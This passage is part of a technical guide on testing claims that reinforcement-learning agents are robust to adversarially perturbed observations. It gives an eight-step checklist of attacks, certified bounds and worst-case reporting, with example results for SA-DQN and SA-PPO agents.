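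Trying many attackers introduces a smaller error in the other direction. If 50 attackers were equally strong, the lowest of their 50 measured averages would fall about 2.2 standard errors below their true average by luck. A tester should therefore run that attacker again on new episodes and report the new result.

### Tests for a claim of robustness

An agent claimed to be robust to altered observations should pass all the tests below at the same budget. The tests are listed roughly in order of increasing compute, and a large loss of reward in any of them is enough to reject the claim.

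1. Measure the defended agent's reward without an attack and under random noise.

2. Run PGD and TPGD from several random starts, and add EOTPGD if the policy or the defence is random. These need no training and quickly expose a weak agent or a mistake in the attack code. Raise ε until the agent fails, to confirm that the attacks work at all. Passing at the intended budget means only that the agent is ready for harder tests.

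3. Run PGD on the agent's own value estimate, and Robust Sarsa in case that estimate is misleading.

4. Train SA-RL and PA-AD attackers against this particular agent, with at least two learning algorithms and dozens of settings each. For an agent with memory, add an attack that coordinates its perturbations over time, such as CIVA or AAT.

5. Include attacks unlike the ones used in training. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work by Korkmaz (2023), who found that robustly trained Atari agents were still vulnerable to perturbation directions that don't depend on the agent's policy.

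6. Repeat the training of the agent from several random seeds, and test every resulting agent.

7. Compute a guarantee where the method allows it. For SA-DQN on the game BankHeist, a proof covered over 98% of the agent's action choices at ε = 1/255, and no attack noticeably lowered its score.

8. Report the lowest reward under any attack, with the number of attackers tried. An average over attacks can hide a complete failure. The SA-PPO agent on Ant averaged 2,855 over five attacks, including random noise, but earned −1,296 under PA-AD.
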